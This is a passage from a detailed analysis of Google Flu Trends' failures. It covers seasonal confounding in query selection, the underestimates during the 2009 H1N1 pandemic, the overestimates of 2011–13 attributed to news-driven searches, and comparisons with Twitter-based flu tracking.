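Hansen and colleagues then calculated the average ILI level for each week of the year and subtracted it from the actual figures. The residual shows whether a week had more or less illness than is normal for that time of year. A query about spring training can closely match the average year, but it can't match this residual. When they ranked the same 100 queries by their correlation with the residual, 19 of the top 21 were about illness, and all 21 illness queries were in the top 23.

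A better-looking list did not make the estimates much better. For the period from April 2009 to July 2015, a model using only searches had a root mean square error of 0.390 with the re-ranked queries and 0.413 with Google Correlate's own ranking. Hansen and colleagues also tried models that included ILI figures from the previous weeks:

| Queries added to the previous three weeks' ILI figures | Root mean square error |
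|---|---|
| None | 0.333 |
| Those that best matched the residual | 0.310 |
| Those that best matched a smooth yearly cycle | 0.280 |

The most seasonal queries gave the lowest error. The best model used 11 of them, and only four were about illness.

Hansen and colleagues left the full explanation to future work. One plausible reason is that the recent ILI figures already showed whether the season was unusual, so the queries were most useful for adding the usual seasonal pattern. They also refitted their model every week on the latest 104 weeks of data, so it could give less weight to a query that had stopped working. The first version of GFT had neither advantage, which made seasonal queries much riskier there. Hansen and colleagues still warned that their own models' estimates would probably be inaccurate if ILI departed strongly from its usual seasonal pattern.

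Another remedy is to choose queries partly by their meaning. Morris describes later work by Vasileios Lampos and colleagues, who scored each query on how close its wording was to a set of flu-related phrases. This removed queries such as "skiing," and they got their best estimates by combining the score with correlation. But once queries are filtered by meaning, the topics of the chosen queries can no longer be used to check the method. The filter is also less suited to removing queries about other winter illnesses, because their wording can be close to that of flu queries.

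### Overfitting, seasonality and later change

Critics of GFT often use "overfitting" for any query that matched the past and then failed. In *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019) distinguish data with an informative relationship to disease from data whose relationship is coincidental. They use "deceptiveness" for the risk of mistaking coincidental data for informative data. An informative query can also stop working later, which is a separate problem from both overfitting and deceptiveness.

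| Problem | Why the query matched in the past | When it fails | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | By accident | As soon as new data arrive | Testing on weeks that played no part in the choice |
| Seasonal confounding | Flu and the searches both follow the time of year | When flu comes at an unusual time or is unusually mild or severe | Removing the yearly average, or an outbreak outside winter |
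| Later change | Ill people really did make the searches | When people begin to search differently | Continued comparison with official figures |

Google could have guarded against overfitting with more data and stricter tests, and against seasonal confounding with a better choice of queries. These measures can't protect against a later change in the relation between searches and flu, because the relation is real when the queries are chosen and every test on past data will confirm it.

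It can be hard to tell afterward which problem occurred. Cook and colleagues found that searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" followed ILI closely until 2009 but fell well short of it during the pandemic, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to match it. The records from before the pandemic fit two explanations. The bronchitis and pneumonia searches may always have been winter queries that didn't depend much on influenza, or people with flu may have made them in earlier years and stopped in 2009.

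## The 2009 pandemic and a change in what sick people searched for

GFT's first test outside the usual flu season came in spring 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus spread from Mexico to the United States. Ginsberg and colleagues had worried that panic in a pandemic might push GFT's estimates too high. Instead, the estimates were too low until Google replaced the model in September.

On April 29, Google's *Experimental Flu Trends for Mexico* (2009) described the US estimates as "still generally low." This was reasonable with so few confirmed cases, but the estimates remained low as the virus spread. For the week ending September 5, the CDC put influenza-like illness (ILI) at 3.55% of doctor visits, above the national baseline of 2.4%, while GFT's estimate was 0.83%. This comparison comes from *U.S. Flu Forecasts* (2009), posted on September 16 on the website of Jurgen Doornik, an econometrician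 at Oxford.

In *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data*, Doornik (2010) found that the estimates from early July to early September differed from the CDC's figures by 68% on average. He pointed out that GFT could never recover from such an error because the model was static. Searches were its only input, so the weekly official figures had no effect on the next estimate, even though they showed the error. Doornik had told Google about the failure that summer.

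### Two waves

Cook and colleagues divided the pandemic into a first wave, from March 29 to August 2, and a second, from August 2 to the end of December. They kept running the original model throughout, although the public website switched to a new one on September 24. The table compares both models with the CDC's figures. The typical error is the root mean square error, in percentage points.

| | Before the pandemic | First wave | Second wave |
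|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: correlation | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Original model: typical error | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Revised model: correlation | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Revised model: typical error | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The original model's correlation recovered in the second wave, but its errors nearly tripled. Its estimates rose and fell with the CDC's figures and peaked in the same week of October, but the peak was much too low. Over both waves, the estimates were too low by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The correlation for the whole pandemic was 0.91, as high as it had been before, so anyone judging the model by correlation alone would have noticed nothing wrong.

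### What sick people typed

Cook and colleagues applied GFT's method to one category of queries at a time, and in some cases to a single query. They compared the resulting estimates with the CDC's figures to find out which searches no longer matched them.

Queries about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms were the largest category. They made up 48% of the original model's search volume by this count (41% by the figures in the 2009 paper). Before the pandemic, the volume of these searches was fairly steady for a given level of ILI visits. During the pandemic, people searched for complications less than expected for the number of visits, which lowered the overall estimate.

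In the illustrative equation given earlier, this is a fall in *a*, the fraction of ill people's searches that use the model's queries. If 3.55% of people were ill in September and the old constants gave an estimate of 0.83%, *a* must have fallen by about three quarters, from 0.02 to 0.005, assuming that nothing else changed. This is only a rough guide, because the constants are invented and the two percentages are really shares of doctor visits. If worried people were also searching more, which raises *b*, then *a* must have fallen even further.

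*a* can fall even when ill people search just as much, because they may be using words that aren't on Google's list. Someone with a fever who typed "swine flu" in May 2009 contributed nothing to the estimate. In *Flu Trends comes to Europe* (2009), Google explained that it left this query out because people were more likely to type it after seeing headlines than because they were ill. Cook and colleagues gave a statistical reason: queries specific to the pandemic had not matched ILI in earlier seasons and might not match it in later ones. Both reasons are sound, but leaving the query out also excluded searches by any ill people who used it.

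When Cook and colleagues built a separate model from each category of search, all but one gave estimates that were too low. Searches for names of influenza increased in the early months, but they made up only about 1% of the search volume in the original model.

It is less clear why sick people's searches changed. The time of year may have mattered, since people may describe the same illness differently in summer. Google could not have known this in advance, because it had fitted the original model only to weeks within the flu season. The patients' ages may also have mattered. According to the technical appendix to *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, 60% of reported cases whose age was known were between 5 and 24 years old, and only 1.4% were 65 or older. A parent looking up a child's fever may not use the same words as an adult with a lingering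 cough. The true age pattern was probably less skewed toward the young, though, because worried doctors and parents were more likely to have children tested.

The pandemic data also can't show whether the complication queries had merely followed the winter all along. The second wave peaked in October, about ten weeks earlier than the peak of any of the six previous seasons, so both waves came when winter-related searches would be uncommon. The estimates would have been too low whether the queries followed the winter or sick people had changed what they searched for.

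### The September revision

Google launched the revised model on September 24, 2009. The engineers kept the same basic method but added ILI figures from March 29 to September 13, 2009 to the earlier data and considered less common queries. The new model had about 160 queries, compared with about 40 in the original by Cook and colleagues' count. Many of the new queries were rare, so the revised set's combined search volume was only a quarter of the original's. The two models shared 11 queries.

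| Type of query | Share of volume, original model | Share of volume, revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Complications and their symptoms | 48% | 17% |
| Symptoms of influenza | 8% | 69% |
| Related diseases | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotics | 12% | 0% |
| Cold and flu remedies | 12% | 4% |
| Names for influenza | under 1% | 3% |

The revised list was much more directly about flu. Queries containing the word "flu" rose from 2% of the volume to 38%.

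Sources disagree about how Google compiled this list. Cook and colleagues do not mention selecting queries by hand, but *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a 2013 study by Donald Olson and colleagues, describes "a qualitative decision process" for adding them. Santillana (2014) objected that Google had excluded queries based on the investigators' opinion rather than on evidence. If people chose some of the queries, the list's sensible topics are weaker evidence for the method than those of the original list.

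The revised model's correlation of 0.95 in the first wave measures something different from the original's 0.29. The original model estimated the wave from queries that Google had chosen before the virus existed. For the revised model, Google chose queries and fitted the equation using the CDC's figures for every week of that wave. The 0.95 therefore shows that some of the many millions of queries people entered had followed the wave closely. The revised estimates were made after the wave, so officials could not have used them in May.

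Even the 0.99 for the second wave is partly a fit to known data, because the training data also included the first six weeks of that wave. The fair test of the revised model began in late September, with data it had not been trained on. Olson and colleagues found that its national estimates tracked the CDC's figures closely for the rest of 2009 and peaked at 7.1%, compared with the official 7.7%. Over the whole autumn, however, its estimates captured only 74% of the illness above normal levels.

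The spring wave hit New York City much harder than the country as a whole. In retrospective estimates, the revised model captured 94% of the excess illness nationally, but 71% in the Mid-Atlantic states and only 28% in the city. The city's figures come from emergency departments rather than the CDC's network, so the levels aren't strictly comparable. Still, Google seems to have fitted the revised model to the national course of the wave without capturing how searches responded where the outbreak was worst.

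The mix of searches within the new model also kept changing. Searches for specific symptoms such as fever fell from 39% of the model's search volume before the pandemic to 28% in the first wave and 20% in the second. Searches for names for influenza rose from 3% to 11% and then fell to 8%, while general queries about flu symptoms fell from 30% to 28% and then rose to 38%. The total stayed accurate because these changes largely offset one another, but the method did not guarantee that they would. Santillana criticized the revised model as still static because it assumed that queries that worked in one year would work equally well years later.

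### A slight underestimate or a complete miss

Google's staff later played down the failure. Cook and colleagues concluded in 2011 that both the original model and the 2009 revision had performed well before and during the pandemic, although they acknowledged that the original did poorly in the first wave. In 2013, Copeland and colleagues described the revision as a response to "slightly underestimating" the pandemic. Olson and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that GFT had completely missed the first wave.

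Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measured. The first-wave errors were modest in percentage points. The original model's estimates peaked at 1.5% of visits in the spring, while the CDC's peaked at 2.7%, and the typical error was 0.8 points. An error of that size would hardly matter at the height of a severe winter.

Olson and colleagues instead measured how much of the outbreak GFT had captured. They used Serfling regression, a standard method that estimates the ILI level expected at each time of year without an epidemic, and counted anything above that level as excess illness. Over the spring wave, the weekly excess added up to 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in GFT's, which means the original model captured 3% of the wave.

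The second measure is more relevant for an early-warning system. Copeland and colleagues themselves wrote that they judged accuracy mainly by the start and peak of a season and treated its size as secondary. GFT failed by that standard in the spring, because its national estimates never stayed above the epidemic threshold long enough for Olson and colleagues to identify a start.

The word "slightly" is also hard to defend in percentage points once the summer and autumn are included. Copeland and colleagues report that GFT's largest national error between its launch and the 2012–13 season was 1.13 points, but in the week ending September 5, 2009, the public estimate was 2.7 points too low. Their figure probably comes from the revised model, because Google had replaced the original estimates for past weeks with the new model's. After September 2009, the website's chart therefore showed a close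 match for a wave that GFT had missed at the time.

Two studies report very different correlations between the original model's estimates and the CDC's figures in the first wave. Cook and colleagues found 0.29, while Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95. Cook's team started in late March and left out the weeks of April 27 and May 3 because of the enormous media attention. Olson's team started on April 26 and kept those two weeks, when ILI visits jumped. Including weeks from before the virus arrived probably lowered Cook's figure, because GFT was close to the CDC's figures then and far below them afterward.

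GFT responded only weakly to the outbreak. In the Mid-Atlantic states, its estimate rose by 0.11 percentage points for each extra percentage point of ILI visits, and in New York City by 0.05.

Some health officials had seen a risk of this kind. Olson, Baer and colleagues used data from before the pandemic in *Searching for better flu surveillance*. They suggested that Google might have fitted its model too closely to quiet periods and seasonal peaks, and that the model might therefore miss the early waves officials most need to detect.

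### Visits changed too

GFT's errors in 2009 are measured against the CDC's count of doctor visits, which rises when sick people are more likely to see a doctor. Telephone surveys suggest that they were more likely to do so that spring. In 2007, 42% of adults with ILI in nine states said they had sought care, according to the appendix to *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*. A similar survey in May 2009 found 52%. *Influenza-like illness in the community during the emergence of 2009 pandemic influenza* (Reed, Angulo and colleagues, 2011) likewise reports that half of adults who were ill that April had sought care. By autumn the figure had fallen back to 43%, according to the CDC's *Information on 2009 H1N1 impact by Race and Ethnicity* (2010).

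Cook and colleagues give a larger drop, from 61% in the first wave to 43% in the second. They describe both numbers as shares of outpatient visits, but the 43% is evidently the CDC's figure for the share of ill people who sought care.

An increase from 42% to 52% in the share of sick people who sought care would raise ILI visits by about a quarter with no change in illness. This could explain part of the gap in the spring, when the official peak was 1.8 times GFT's. It can't explain the original model's errors in the autumn, when they were largest, because people then sought care about as often as in 2007.

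The official count was least reliable in the last week of April, when the pandemic first dominated the news and ILI visits jumped. Stoto (2012), in *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness*, argues that much of the jump reflected concern rather than infection. Laboratories tested 30,020 specimens that week, up from 3,911 the week before, but at most 4.6% could have contained the pandemic virus. In one group of 18 hospitals, emergency visits by children rose by 20% in a week, while the share ill enough to be admitted fell from 23% to 18%.

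For that one week, GFT's low estimate may have been a better guide to the amount of influenza than the CDC's figure, but this wasn't true in the following months. By June, about 40% of the specimens tested were positive for influenza, but GFT's national estimates were still below the level expected without an epidemic.

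## The overestimates of 2011 to 2013

Google revised GFT in September 2009 and then did not change the model for almost four years. In January 2013, the revised model's fourth winter, its estimates rose to more than twice the official percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI). Copeland and colleagues at Google published the figures for five weeks around the peak. Their table misprints the date of the second week as December 30, 2013, instead of December 30, 2012.

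| Week beginning | CDC | GFT | Difference in percentage points | GFT too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.83 | 30% |
| December 30, 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 3.97 | 85% |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 5.78 | 133% |
| January 13, 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 6.04 | 134% |
| January 20, 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 5.19 | 123% |

According to Google, GFT's national estimates before that season had been off by 0.30 percentage points on average and never by more than 1.13. The error in the week of January 13 was more than five times the previous maximum.

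GFT's estimate also kept rising until mid-January, even though the official percentage fell by almost a quarter in the week after Christmas. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) found that GFT's peak was 74% higher than the official one and came three weeks later.

The three-week delay makes GFT's timing look worse than it was. Fewer people see a doctor during the Christmas holidays, which raises the share of visits that are for ILI. The number of ILI visits, rather than their share, peaked in the week of January 6, only a week before GFT's estimates did. The holiday effect can't explain why GFT's estimates were too high, though, because the gap was widest in January, after the holidays.

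### What people could tell in January

At first the high estimates looked like an early warning. On January 9, Oremus (2013), in *Google Flu Trends Says We're Having the Worst Season on Record*, reported that GFT's latest estimate was 8.9%, higher than at the height of the 2009 pandemic. The newest official figure, for the week ending December 29, was 5.6%, according to CIDRAP News' *US flu activity continues to rise sharply* (2013). Michael Jhung, a medical officer in the CDC's influenza division, told Oremus that 8.9% would mean the most widespread outbreak in decades. He said this would not shock him, because he saw hints in his own models that the virus had not yet peaked, but he wasn't ready to predict such an outbreak. A Google spokeswoman said that GFT had continued to match the CDC's data well, except in the spring of 2009.

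Two days later the CDC published its figure for the following week, which had fallen to 4.3%, while GFT's estimate for that week had risen to 8.6%. Keith Winstein, a computer science graduate student at MIT, drew attention to the gap, which was the largest so far. In WBUR's *More On Google Flu Trends* (2013), he said it was "too soon to tell whether Google is wrong or just prescient." If the next official figure had jumped to 9%, GFT would have given a good early warning.

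In *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, Winstein (2013) plotted the data available on January 26 and found a gap of 6.3 points between Google's estimate and the CDC's figure for the week ending January 19. Late reports raised the CDC's provisional figures only a little. The figure for the last week of December went from 5.6% to 6.1%, and the gap for the week ending January 19 shrank to 6.04 points. Incomplete reporting therefore accounts for very little of the error, though even an error this large took a couple of weeks to confirm.

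### How many extra searches the error implies

Running GFT's log-odds equation backwards shows how unusual the searches must have been. Google did not publish the slope, so suppose that it was 1. The calculation for the week of January 13 is then:

- The official 4.52% corresponds to odds of 0.0452/0.9548 = 0.0473, and log-odds of −3.05.
- GFT's 10.56% corresponds to odds of 0.1056/0.8944 = 0.1181, and log-odds of −2.14.
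- The difference is 0.91, and e^0.91 is about 2.5.

The intercept is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. The odds of a flu search were therefore about 2.5 times what they should have been for that level of illness. Because flu queries are a tiny share of all searches, their share was also about 2.5 times what it should have been. This means around 60% of the searches GFT counted that week were in excess of what the official figure implied.

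The result depends on the assumed slope. A slope of 0.8 would require 3.1 times the expected odds, and a slope of 1.2 would require 2.1 times. With a slope of 1, the multiple was already 1.3 in the week of December 23 and rose to 1.9 and then 2.5 over the next two weeks. The calculation doesn't show where the extra searches came from. The main candidates are searches by people who were worried but not ill, and changes Google made to its search engine.

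### Large errors in a mild season

The overestimates had begun well before that winter. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, compared GFT with the CDC's data from August 21, 2011 to September 1, 2013, and found that GFT's estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the first week of 2012, it was about 65% too high.

Google's own review includes that week. It was the one with the 1.13-point error, the largest before the 2012–13 season, when GFT estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%. The same error can look minor or serious depending on how one expresses it:

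- **Absolute error** is GFT's estimate minus the CDC's figure, in percentage points.
- **Proportional error** is that difference divided by the CDC's figure.

GFT's absolute error in the first week of 2012 was about a fifth of its error in the corresponding week a year later, but its proportional error was about half as large (65% against 133%). The earlier problem was easy to overlook in absolute terms because there was so little flu in 2011–12. The official percentage peaked at only 2.4%, in mid-March, according to the CDC. If GFT had been 65% too high in a week when the official figure was 4.52%, its error would have been almost three points.

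Proportional error is also more natural for comparing this model's errors across seasons, because its equation links proportional changes in searches to proportional changes in the estimate. A model that has become too sensitive to searching will therefore make small absolute errors in a mild winter and large ones in a severe winter, even if nothing else about it changes.

But proportional error can exaggerate trivial mistakes. If the official figure is 0.6% and GFT estimates 1%, GFT is 67% too high, but no health official would act differently because of it. The error in January 2012 was more consequential. The CDC's baseline for the season was 2.4%, so GFT was above the level that marks a flu season while the official figure was well below it. GFT's estimate that week was also higher than any figure the CDC reported all season.

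Martin and colleagues measured GFT's error as a proportion of the official percentage for the three seasons from 2010 to 2013. In the 29 weeks when the official percentage was above its baseline, GFT was within 10% of it only twice and never within 5%. The CDC counted 15 weeks above baseline in 2012–13, so GFT was also off by more than 10% in at least 12 of the other 14 weeks. Some of those errors may have been underestimates, since GFT was slightly too low in the Mid-Atlantic region in 2010–11.

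Kandula and Shaman argue that GFT's poor reputation is mostly due to one season. They calculated the mean squared error of its estimates nationally and in ten regions, leaving out the summer. Taking the square root gives a typical error in percentage points.

| Season | Mean squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 0.274 | 0.5 |
| 2010–11 | 0.545 | 0.7 |
| 2011–12 | 0.353 | 0.6 |
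| 2012–13 | 5.847 | 2.4 |
| 2013–14 | 0.290 | 0.5 |
| 2014–15 | 0.338 | 0.6 |

By this measure, Google Flu Trends performed about as usual in 2011–12, and slightly better than in the season before. Even in 2012–13, three quarters of the squared errors were below 2.66, and a minority of very large errors dominated the average. The CDC's first-release figures had a typical error of 0.4 points that season.

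Both accounts can be right because they use different measures. Squared error in percentage points is an absolute measure, so it tends to be small in a mild season. It also treats overestimates and underestimates the same. Kandula and Shaman's finding that GFT's errors were usually modest is therefore compatible with Lazer and colleagues' finding that almost all of them were in the same direction for two years. A run of errors in one direction is a sign of drift, a change in the relation between an instrument's reading and what it is supposed to measure.

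Google's staff evaluated the model after every season, so they could have noticed the problem before the severe winter. The average error of 0.30 points supports their view that the model was doing well, but the 65% error in the first week of 2012 does not.

### A high correlation in the worst season

A correlation check would also have shown little wrong with GFT in 2012–13. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Donald Olson and colleagues compared GFT with surveillance data for the United States, the Mid-Atlantic region and New York City. They measured excess illness, as in their analysis of the pandemic.

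| 2012–13 season | United States | Mid-Atlantic | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Surveillance peak | 6.1% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| GFT peak | 10.6% | 13.0% | 12.7% |
| GFT's excess illness as a multiple of the surveillance figure | 2.68 | 2.08 | 2.96 |
| Rise in GFT per one-point rise in ILI visits | 1.91 | 2.29 | 2.63 |
| How early GFT put the start of the season | 8 weeks | 9 weeks | 11 weeks |

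New York City had both the highest R² and the greatest exaggeration, which is possible because R² does not depend on the slope. If GFT had been accurate, it would have risen by about one point for each extra point of ILI visits. Nationally it rose by 1.91 points, but consistently enough to give an R² of 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.88 for 2011–12, when the errors were much smaller.

An R² of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.95, which is that high because both series were low in October, high in midwinter and lower again by the end of March. This shared seasonal pattern hid a disagreement when the estimates mattered most. In the five weeks of Google's table, the correlation was about −0.76, because GFT's estimates mostly rose after official visits had fallen.

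GFT's estimates correlated less closely with official figures across several seasons combined than within each season. Nationally, R² was 0.98 in 2009–10, 0.95 in 2010–11, 0.88 in 2011–12 and 0.90 in 2012–13, but 0.73 over the whole period from September 2009 to March 2013. This is probably because the same level of illness corresponded to different estimates in different winters. When official visits peaked at 7.7% in autumn 2009, GFT's peak was 7.1%, but in January 2013 GFT estimated 10.6% when the official figure was 4.5%. No single line fits both winters well. Checking the correlation season by season would therefore have concealed the drift.

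The excess-illness ratios are higher than the peak ratios. Nationally, GFT's peak was 1.74 times the official figure, but its excess illness over the season was 2.68 times the official figure. Subtracting the normal level from both series makes the ratio larger. The season total also includes the weeks after Christmas, when GFT kept rising, and probably the extra weeks in autumn when only GFT indicated an epidemic.

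GFT's estimates showed the flu season starting in late September 2012, while the CDC's data showed it starting in mid to late November. GFT had also been early the year before, by eight weeks, showing a start in late December instead of late February as in the official data. Olson and colleagues dated the start of a season by when a series first stayed above its usual range for the time of year, so persistently high estimates would cross that threshold too soon. These were serious failures by Google's own standard, because Google had given priority to estimating the start and peak of a season.

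A simple local correction also would not have fixed the 2009 model's errors in New York City. The model captured only 28% of the city's excess illness in the spring wave of the pandemic, even in retrospect, but it reported almost three times the actual amount in 2012–13, so any factor that fixed one error would have made the other worse.

### Errors that could be predicted

GFT's estimates were higher than the official figure in 100 of the 108 weeks. If its errors had been equally likely to fall in either direction, about 54 weeks would have been too high. Lazer and colleagues also report strong evidence of autocorrelation, which means that the error in one week helps to predict the error in the next. The 108 weeks are therefore weaker evidence than 108 separate tests would be, but part of each error was also avoidable.

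On January 18, 2013, for example, the CDC published its figure for the week of January 6, which was about 5.8 points lower than GFT's estimate. Two days later, Google finalized a new estimate of 10.56%. Subtracting the earlier error would have given 10.56 − 5.78 = 4.78%, only 0.26 points above the official figure.

Correcting all four weeks after Christmas week in the same way reduces the average error from 5.2 points to 1.3, based on the settled official figures. The provisional figures would give slightly different results. The correction works less well when the error is changing quickly. In the week of December 30, it would still have left GFT 2.1 points too high, because the error had more than doubled in a week.

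If an estimate fully uses the available information, nobody can predict its remaining error from that information. GFT's errors were predictable from public official figures, so the model did not use all the useful information available.

Lazer and colleagues found that the errors were seasonal too, so the date alone would have helped predict them. One possible explanation is that GFT exaggerated flu levels, so its errors were largest when flu was most common. Another is that some of its search queries tracked winter rather than flu. The 2011–12 season slightly supports the second explanation, because GFT's largest error came in the first week of January, more than two months before flu visits peaked. One mild season is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

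### The report in *Nature*

In February 2013, Nature, which had published the original GFT paper, ran Declan Butler's article *When Google got flu wrong*. The article reported that GFT's estimate for the Christmas peak was almost double the CDC's and that some state estimates were even further off. Later accounts often cite it as saying that GFT's estimate was more than double the official figure. The ratio depends on whether one compares the peaks or a single week. GFT's highest estimate was 1.74 times the CDC's highest figure, but its estimate for the week of January 13 was 2.34 times the CDC's figure for that week.

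Google declined to comment. Several researchers suggested that news coverage had led people who weren't ill to search for flu. The article called the error a temporary setback for a promising method and predicted that GFT would recover once Google had refined its models.

John Brownstein, an epidemiologist at Harvard Medical School who helped set up a rival tracking system based on volunteers' reports, said of such models, "You need to recalibrate them every year." Google had not done this since 2009. Alain-Jacques Valleron, who founded France's network of reporting doctors in 1984, thought the new systems depended too much on the old ones to replace them. GFT did depend on the CDC's data, which Google used to build the model and others used to discover that it was wrong. Lyn Finelli, who led flu surveillance at the CDC, said she still looked at GFT "all the time" alongside other sources,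 in case it showed something that her own systems had missed.

The article was optimistic partly because of GFT's earlier record, which it described as remarkably good apart from the 2009 pandemic. When it was published, GFT had been overestimating flu in most weeks for about a year and a half, but this became widely known only through later analyses of proportional error.

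## Searches by people who were worried but not ill

Google blamed the January 2013 error on heavy news coverage of flu. Copeland and colleagues concluded that the coverage had led people who weren't ill to search for flu, and that these searches continued for much of the season. They described a "protracted surge" in several of GFT's queries that did not reflect a high level of flu.

The only evidence they published for this was a chart of GFT's error against the volume of flu news. They did not report checking whether the extra searchers were ill.

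In the illustrative equation used earlier, Q = g[pa + (1 − p)b], Google's explanation corresponds to a rise in *b*, the fraction of well people's searches that are about flu. Suppose that 4.52% of people were ill in the week of January 13 and that the old constants gave an estimate of 10.56%. If ill people normally search for flu 100 times as often as well people, *b* must have risen to 7.3 times its usual value. If they search only 15 times as often, which is closer to the result of the survey by Wojcik and colleagues, *b* must have risen to 1.9 times its usual value. These figures are rough, but the lower one shows that Google's explanation doesn't require a panic.

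The same survey suggests who some of these people are. Mothers tended to make many flu searches whether or not their children were ill. Fathers made almost nine times as many when a child had symptoms, although the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 42). People who searched a lot in general also searched more for flu, even without symptoms.

### Spike detectors and the secret list

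Google expected news stories to cause some extra searches, so its engineers built "spike detectors" that compared the latest count of flu-related queries with the range expected from past variation. If a count rose too sharply, the system treated the increase as "inorganic" and removed it from the model. Google had known since 2008 that most spikes caused by news last three to seven days, and it designed the detectors for spikes of that length. In 2012–13 the searches stayed high all season, and the detectors did not remove them.

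A detector that used only search counts could hardly have done better, because a real epidemic also raises flu searches for weeks. A rule that removed every long increase would have removed real epidemics too. To tell epidemics from widespread worry, Google needed outside information, such as the volume of news or the delayed official figures.

News can also affect searches for longer than a week. *News trends and web search query of HIV/AIDS in Hong Kong* found effects that lasted up to ten weeks.

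After the *New York Times* printed one of GFT's queries in 2008, readers who were probably curious rather than worried drove up searches for it. Copeland and colleagues argued that publishing the whole list of queries would skew the model and make it useless. *InformationWeek* agreed that the method had to stay private, or someone would try to bias it.

This argument is reasonable, especially for the 2009 model, which used many rare queries that a few thousand curious readers could have distorted. But secrecy did not protect GFT from the effects of ordinary flu news. Someone who reads about an epidemic can search for "flu symptoms" without having seen Google's list, which was still secret in January 2013.

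Because Google kept the search queries secret, nobody outside the company could run the most direct test of its explanation, which was to check which queries surged and when. Lazer and colleagues objected that Google also hadn't released its data on news coverage or explained how it had collected them, although these data raised no privacy concerns.

GFT may have contributed to the coverage. *Algorithmic futures*, a paper on GFT's failures during epidemics, says that GFT's own overestimates aggravated the coverage. A high estimate leads to a news story, the story prompts more searches, and those searches raise the next estimate. Oremus's January 9 article, which reported that GFT had passed its 2009 peak, is one such story. How much this feedback added to the error is unknown.

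### Telling infection from concern on Twitter

To test Google's explanation, researchers needed data that distinguish people who are ill from people who are only thinking about illness. Tweets are better for this than searches because they are often whole sentences. Someone who tweets "I hope I don't get the flu" is aware of flu but doesn't have it.

Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, used this difference to track the 2012–13 season. They collected tweets containing any of 269 health-related keywords and passed them through three filters, each a statistical model trained on tweets that people had labeled:

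1. The first kept tweets that were about health.
2. The second kept those about influenza.
3. The third kept those reporting an actual infection, in the author or someone else, and discarded those showing only awareness or concern.

The researchers trained the two flu filters on 11,990 tweets from the 2009–10 and 2011–12 seasons. In tests on labeled tweets, about 74% of those that the third filter kept did report an infection, and it found 87% of all such reports. The researchers then divided the weekly number of infection tweets by the total number of tweets in a random sample.

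Unlike GFT, the system was not fitted to the CDC's figures, and the researchers built it before the season started, so comparing it with official data was a fair test. They also compared the system with a simple count of tweets containing flu keywords.

| 2012–13 season | Keyword count | Infection tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the CDC's national figures | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Correlation with New York City emergency visits | 0.72 | 0.88 |
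| Correct direction in the 13 weeks with the largest national changes | 46% | 85% |
| National correlation after removing the seasonal trend | 0.78 | 0.82 |

New York City's health department carried out the city comparison itself.

The keyword count jumped when flu was in the news. It rose after a CDC press release on December 3, around January 1 as many outlets covered the epidemic, and after a CDC press conference on April 5 about a bird flu virus in China. Infection tweets rose only slightly or not at all each time. People were therefore talking about flu more than the amount of illness could explain, and this began before GFT's largest errors.

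For the last row of the table, the researchers removed the seasonal rise and fall by comparing each week's change with the previous week's. On that measure, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the infection tweets had the right level, and getting the level wrong was GFT's main problem that winter.

*A Case Study of the New York City 2012-2013 Influenza Season* (Nagar, Yuan and colleagues, 2014) compared 2,972 hand-sorted tweets from the New York area with daily Google searches for the same four terms: "flu," "influenza," "gripe" (Spanish for flu) and "high fever." The searches correlated very closely with tweets showing awareness of flu (0.93). Searches correlated less closely with emergency visits for flu-like illness (0.68) than tweets about infection did (0.76).

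Both the searches and the awareness tweets jumped by about 600% just after Boston declared a public health emergency on January 10. The Boston announcement could not have made people in New York ill, so the jump is good evidence that news was driving searches.

The timing also fits GFT's error. Nagar and colleagues used searches and infection tweets separately to predict the city's emergency visits over seven weeks. The two methods' errors were within one percentage point of each other in every week except the week of January 13, when GFT's national error was largest. That week, the predictions from searches were off by 15.8% on average and those from infection tweets by 6.9%.

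This comes closest to a direct test of Google's explanation, but the searches were not GFT's own queries. A reader who has just seen a headline is especially likely to type a single word like "flu." The weekly search totals correlated with GFT's estimates at 0.78, so the two were related but far from identical.

### The exchange in *Science*

*Twitter*, a July 2014 letter to *Science* by Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, responded to *The Parable of Google Flu* by arguing that Twitter had advantages over GFT, including data that anyone could obtain. In *Response* (2014), Lazer and three coauthors agreed that not every project using big data had GFT's problems, but they argued that Twitter had problems of its own. Its users and how they used it had changed a great deal within a few years. The company kept adjusting the system that picks trending topics, and large numbers of automated accounts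 posted whatever their customers paid for. People who announce their symptoms in public may also be unrepresentative of those who fall ill.

The reply also cited research by Bodnar and Salathé showing that apparently irrelevant tweets, such as those about zombies, were moderately good indicators of flu. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a system has found reports of illness.

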